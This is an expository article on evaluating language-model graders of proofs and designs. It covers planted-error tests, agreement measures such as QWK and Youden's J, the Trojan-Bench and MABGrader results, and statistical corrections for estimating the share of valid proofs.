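The tester also has to check the answer key. In six of Mahmud's original 120 pairs, the design labeled faulty was sound and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the missed faults. Work labeled correct can also contain real errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 planted errors in which an accurate report of an error that was already there counts as a false alarm. An expert should read each complaint about supposedly correct work before counting it as an invented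 error.

A grader should be tested with the same prompt, materials and output format it will have in later use. Mahmud first had the models give a verdict and then a reason, and in 15 responses the reason supported the opposite verdict. Putting the reason first, with no other change, raised the accuracy of three models by an average of 8 percentage points.

### Checking the reasons

If the grader rejects flawed work, its report should identify the error the tester planted. If it rejects correct work, the tester should separate invented errors from misreadings and over-strict complaints. When the grader accepts work, even correct work, it may be relying on a false claim about the argument.

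A program can do some of this checking, but a crude rule gives too much credit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a report earns 3 points for naming the exact line of a planted error, up to 4 for sharing keywords with the error's description, and 1 for naming the right type of error. A report with at least 2 points counts as a match, so naming the right line is enough, even if the complaint about it is false. Barkallah and colleagues used a stricter rule. They told GPT-5.5 to state the known error in one sentence, such as the exact condition that is missing, and to accept a report only if it identified that same defect.

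Mahmud had two models check the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections of faulty designs. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled as a false claim. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real fault. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, calling 74% of the faulty designs faulty but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%.

Tests like these could also rank models by how well they grade proofs, alongside the usual rankings by how well they solve problems. In one proposal, an expert writes a critique of each flawed proof, and a separate model rates how closely each grader's critique matches the expert's. VerifierBench already works much like this.

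A ranking based only on flawed proofs would favour harsh graders, so verdicts on valid proofs have to count too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, supports choosing graders by Youden's J, which combines the true positive and true negative rates:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts everything or rejects everything. It does not depend on the share of test proofs that are valid.

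### Trojan-Bench

Ospanov and colleagues built Trojan-Bench to test graders that give marks out of 7. They took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and matched the parts of each solution to the marking scheme. They then picked a target mark at random and planted errors that should lower the solution's mark to that target. For example, one problem is about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, and a solution that never shows that nᵏ has at most k digits gets 6 instead of 7.

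The resulting set has 48 solutions and a list of planted errors with 77 entries, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 8 calculation slips. Six entries read "None". If these mark solutions without a planted error, at most six of the 48 solutions are fully correct, so the set is much better for detecting graders that are too generous than graders that invent errors.

Two annotators marked the solutions independently. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large differences between marks more than small ones:

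QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose one marker gives four proofs 0, 2, 5 and 7, and another gives them 0, 3, 5 and 6. The squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. To get the chance figure, we compare each of the first marker's marks with each of the second's. These 16 squared differences average 12.5, so QWK is 1 − 0.5/12.5 = 0.96. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a marker who gives every proof a 7 gets 0 because the two averages are then equal.

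The two annotators reached a QWK of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and marks within one point of each other to 85%. The table compares some of the models with the human marks, using the average of 16 marks from each model.

| Model | With reference solution and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
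| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The best scores in the two columns, 0.69 and 0.53, are also the best of all the models tested, though the test left out today's strongest models.

GPT-5 Mini and Kimi-K2.5 did worse with the extra material. On one solution that deserved 0, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 0.69 without the marking scheme and listed six major flaws. With the scheme, it gave 7 on all 16 attempts and praised the same graph construction it had called a fundamental misunderstanding. Ospanov and colleagues picked this case because the gap was large. They suggest that weaker models match the solution's wording to the items in the scheme, so a solution gets the points for mentioning the right theorem even if it misuses it.

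### The bandit grader

Ospanov and colleagues also proposed a grading method, MABGrader. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best-paying slot machine in a limited number of plays. Here the "machines" are the eight possible marks. The model writes the strongest case it can for each mark, then rates how fair one case is at a time. The program converts each rating to a reward between 0 and 1. After every case has one rating, the program repeatedly picks the mark with the highest value of

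average reward + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the round and N is how often the model has already rated that case. The first term favours marks with convincing cases, and the second favours marks with few ratings. The researchers used 16 ratings and set c to 0.25. When marks tie for the highest reward, the program chooses the lowest.

One test compared MABGrader with the most common of 16 ordinary marks, using the grading prompt of Ma and colleagues. QWK rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi-K2.5. It stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four. The reported improvement of 26.4% is the average of the four models' percentage gains. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaging 16 marks did slightly better than MABGrader, as the table shows.

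Most of MABGrader's gain seems to come from making a case for every mark, not from the bandit rule. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating each of the eight cases five times gave a QWK of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the bandit rule. The rule mainly reduced the number of ratings, from 40 to 16. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme.

With only 48 solutions, small differences between graders could easily be due to chance. If QWK varies about as much as an ordinary correlation, a score of 0.69 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, which includes the human score of 0.76. The true interval is probably wider, because the solutions come from only six problems and solutions to the same problem share most of their text. The set is large enough to show that GPT-4o is a poor grader, but too small to show that the best model is worse than a person.

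### How far human graders agree

Human disagreement also limits what a test can measure, because a grader can't reliably match marks on which experts differ. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge grade about 35% of the proofs in a pilot and about 10% overall. They used the early disagreements to clarify the instructions, but most disagreements arose because a judge overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not prevent.

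If the judges' mistakes are independent, their 90.4% agreement suggests that each is wrong about 5% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because both judges can overlook the same subtle error, in which case they agree and the error stays in the answer key. When two judges disagree, a third reading of the proof is better than averaging their marks, since one of them has often missed something.

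### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination tests, warns that success on artificial errors may not carry over to errors that models make naturally. Mahmud compared the two kinds of error on 42 hardware designs. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Each planted fault changed a single operator, while the real ones were in code that another model had written to look right.

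Natural errors may also come from misunderstandings that a tester would not think to plant. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an illustrative example in which a query counts the industrial sites in one state by searching a database's location column for the state's name. The query runs correctly and its arithmetic is right, but it returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago.

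Planted errors can be easy or hard to find, depending on who plants them. The first set planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* was so basic that the models found the errors too easily. The final set included deletions, such as removing a sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions.

Planted errors can be harder to judge than natural ones. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-27B had a QWK of 0.36 on the altered olympiad solutions but 0.80 on ProofBench, a set of competition proofs written by models. One likely reason is that an altered solution keeps most of the reference solution's structure and wording, so a grader that matches it against the marking scheme finds nearly everything listed there.

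The spread of marks may also explain part of the gap. *RefGrader* (2025) notes that agreement measures tend to be higher when few proofs deserve middling marks. Suppose a grader is wrong by one point on each of four proofs. If the proofs deserve 0, 0, 7 and 7 and it gives them 1, 1, 6 and 6, its QWK is 0.95. If they deserve 3, 3, 4 and 4 and it gives them 2, 2, 5 and 5, its QWK is 0.60. But Qwen3.5-27B's typical error was also smaller on ProofBench, 1.8 points compared with 3.0, so the spread cannot be the whole explanation.

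Planted and natural errors overlap somewhat. Training the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on solutions with planted errors raised its QWK on ProofBench from 0.70 to 0.79. The overlap can be almost complete on a narrow task like multiplication, which can go wrong in far fewer ways than a proof. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), an error generator had 10,000 tries to reproduce each of 100 multiplication errors that a model had made, and it reproduced nearly all of them exactly.

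A thorough test therefore uses natural errors as well as planted ones. *OptArgus* (2026) tests a detector of errors in mathematical optimisation models on correct cases, cases with planted errors and cases with natural errors. Natural cases are harder to label, because experts have to find the errors and one piece of work may contain several that interact. Planted errors are good for checking a grader's reasons, since the tester knows what is wrong, but natural errors give a better idea of how often the grader will be wrong in practice.

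### What an acceptance is worth

On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and 26.7% of invalid ones. If a grader with those rates checked 1,000 attempts at very hard problems, of which only 50 were valid, it would accept about 39 valid proofs and 254 invalid ones. Only 13% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

The grader's rejections are much more reliable than its acceptances. It rejects about 707 of the 1,000 proofs, and only about 11 of those are valid. Using it as a filter could save an expert from reading most of the batch, but it would discard about a fifth of the valid proofs. Its acceptance of a proof would not establish that the proof is valid.

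The grader would have to accept fewer than 0.5% of invalid proofs for nine in ten of its acceptances in this batch to be right. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require a test with about 650 invalid proofs, and the grader would have to reject them all.

### Estimating the share of valid proofs

Often the aim is to find out what share of a whole batch is valid, for instance to compare two models that write proofs. Let v be that share and a the share that the grader accepts. As with the ProverBench scores, the share accepted depends on v and the grader's two rates:

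a = v × TPR + (1 − v) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for v gives

v = (a − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If the grader above accepts 40% of a batch, the corrected share of valid proofs is (0.40 − 0.267)/(0.789 − 0.267), or about 25%. With these rates, the raw score is too high when fewer than about 56% of the proofs are valid, and too low when more are.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model graders. The correction's denominator is Youden's J. If J is 0, the grader accepts valid and invalid proofs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about v.

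The corrected share is uncertain because both the batch and the test are finite. If the batch has n proofs and the test has m₁ valid and m₀ invalid ones, its approximate variance is

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − v)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + v² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

With 1,000 proofs in the batch and 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs in the test, the estimate of 25% has a 95% interval of about 11% to 40%. About three-quarters of the variance comes from having only 100 invalid test proofs. Adding more of them would narrow the interval, but grading a larger batch would barely change it.

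Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 test items are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That example is unusually favourable because the corrected share is exactly zero and they cut the interval off at zero.

Experts could instead mark 200 proofs drawn at random from the batch, without using the grader. If 25% were valid, the interval would be about 19% to 31%, less than half as wide. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if half the batch is valid and the two rates are equal, the grader is worth using for the same amount of expert work only if each rate exceeds about 85%. None of the seven graders they examined on one set of human preferences was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier set. A weaker grader can still save work if the results of one test are used for many batches.

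### When the error rates do not carry over

Using one test for many batches assumes that the grader accepts the same share of valid proofs, and the same share of invalid ones, in each batch as in the test. The share of proofs that are valid may change. Lee and colleagues show that this correction still works when that share changes, while several others fail.

The assumption fails when the new errors are easier or harder to detect than those used to test the grader. Suppose a stronger solver makes subtler mistakes, and the grader's true negative rate falls from 73.3% to 63.3%. If 10% of the new proofs are valid, the grader accepts 41% of them, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimate of 27% valid. Dividing by J turns a ten-point change in the grader's error rate into a 17-point error in the result. Planted errors that are too easy to detect cause the same problem by inflating the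 measured true negative rate. VerifierBench's rates would not suit an ordinary batch either, since Kong and colleagues chose proofs that are hard to judge.

Comparisons between solvers are especially easy to get wrong. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. The grader's J was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each solver and not using shared error rates if the values clearly differ.

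*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that when a grader supplies training rewards, its errors shift as the solver improves, so its accuracy measured before training is a poor guide. The survey recommends testing the grader on the solver's own output.

A safer method is to have experts mark a random sample of each new batch and use it to adjust the grader's score:

corrected share = share of the batch the grader accepts + (share of the sample experts accept − share of the sample the grader accepts)

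If the grader accepts 40% of the batch and 41% of the sample, and experts accept 26% of the sample, the corrected share is 25%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method performed much better than shared error rates when the grader treated two solvers differently. Its drawback is that experts must mark a sample from every new batch.
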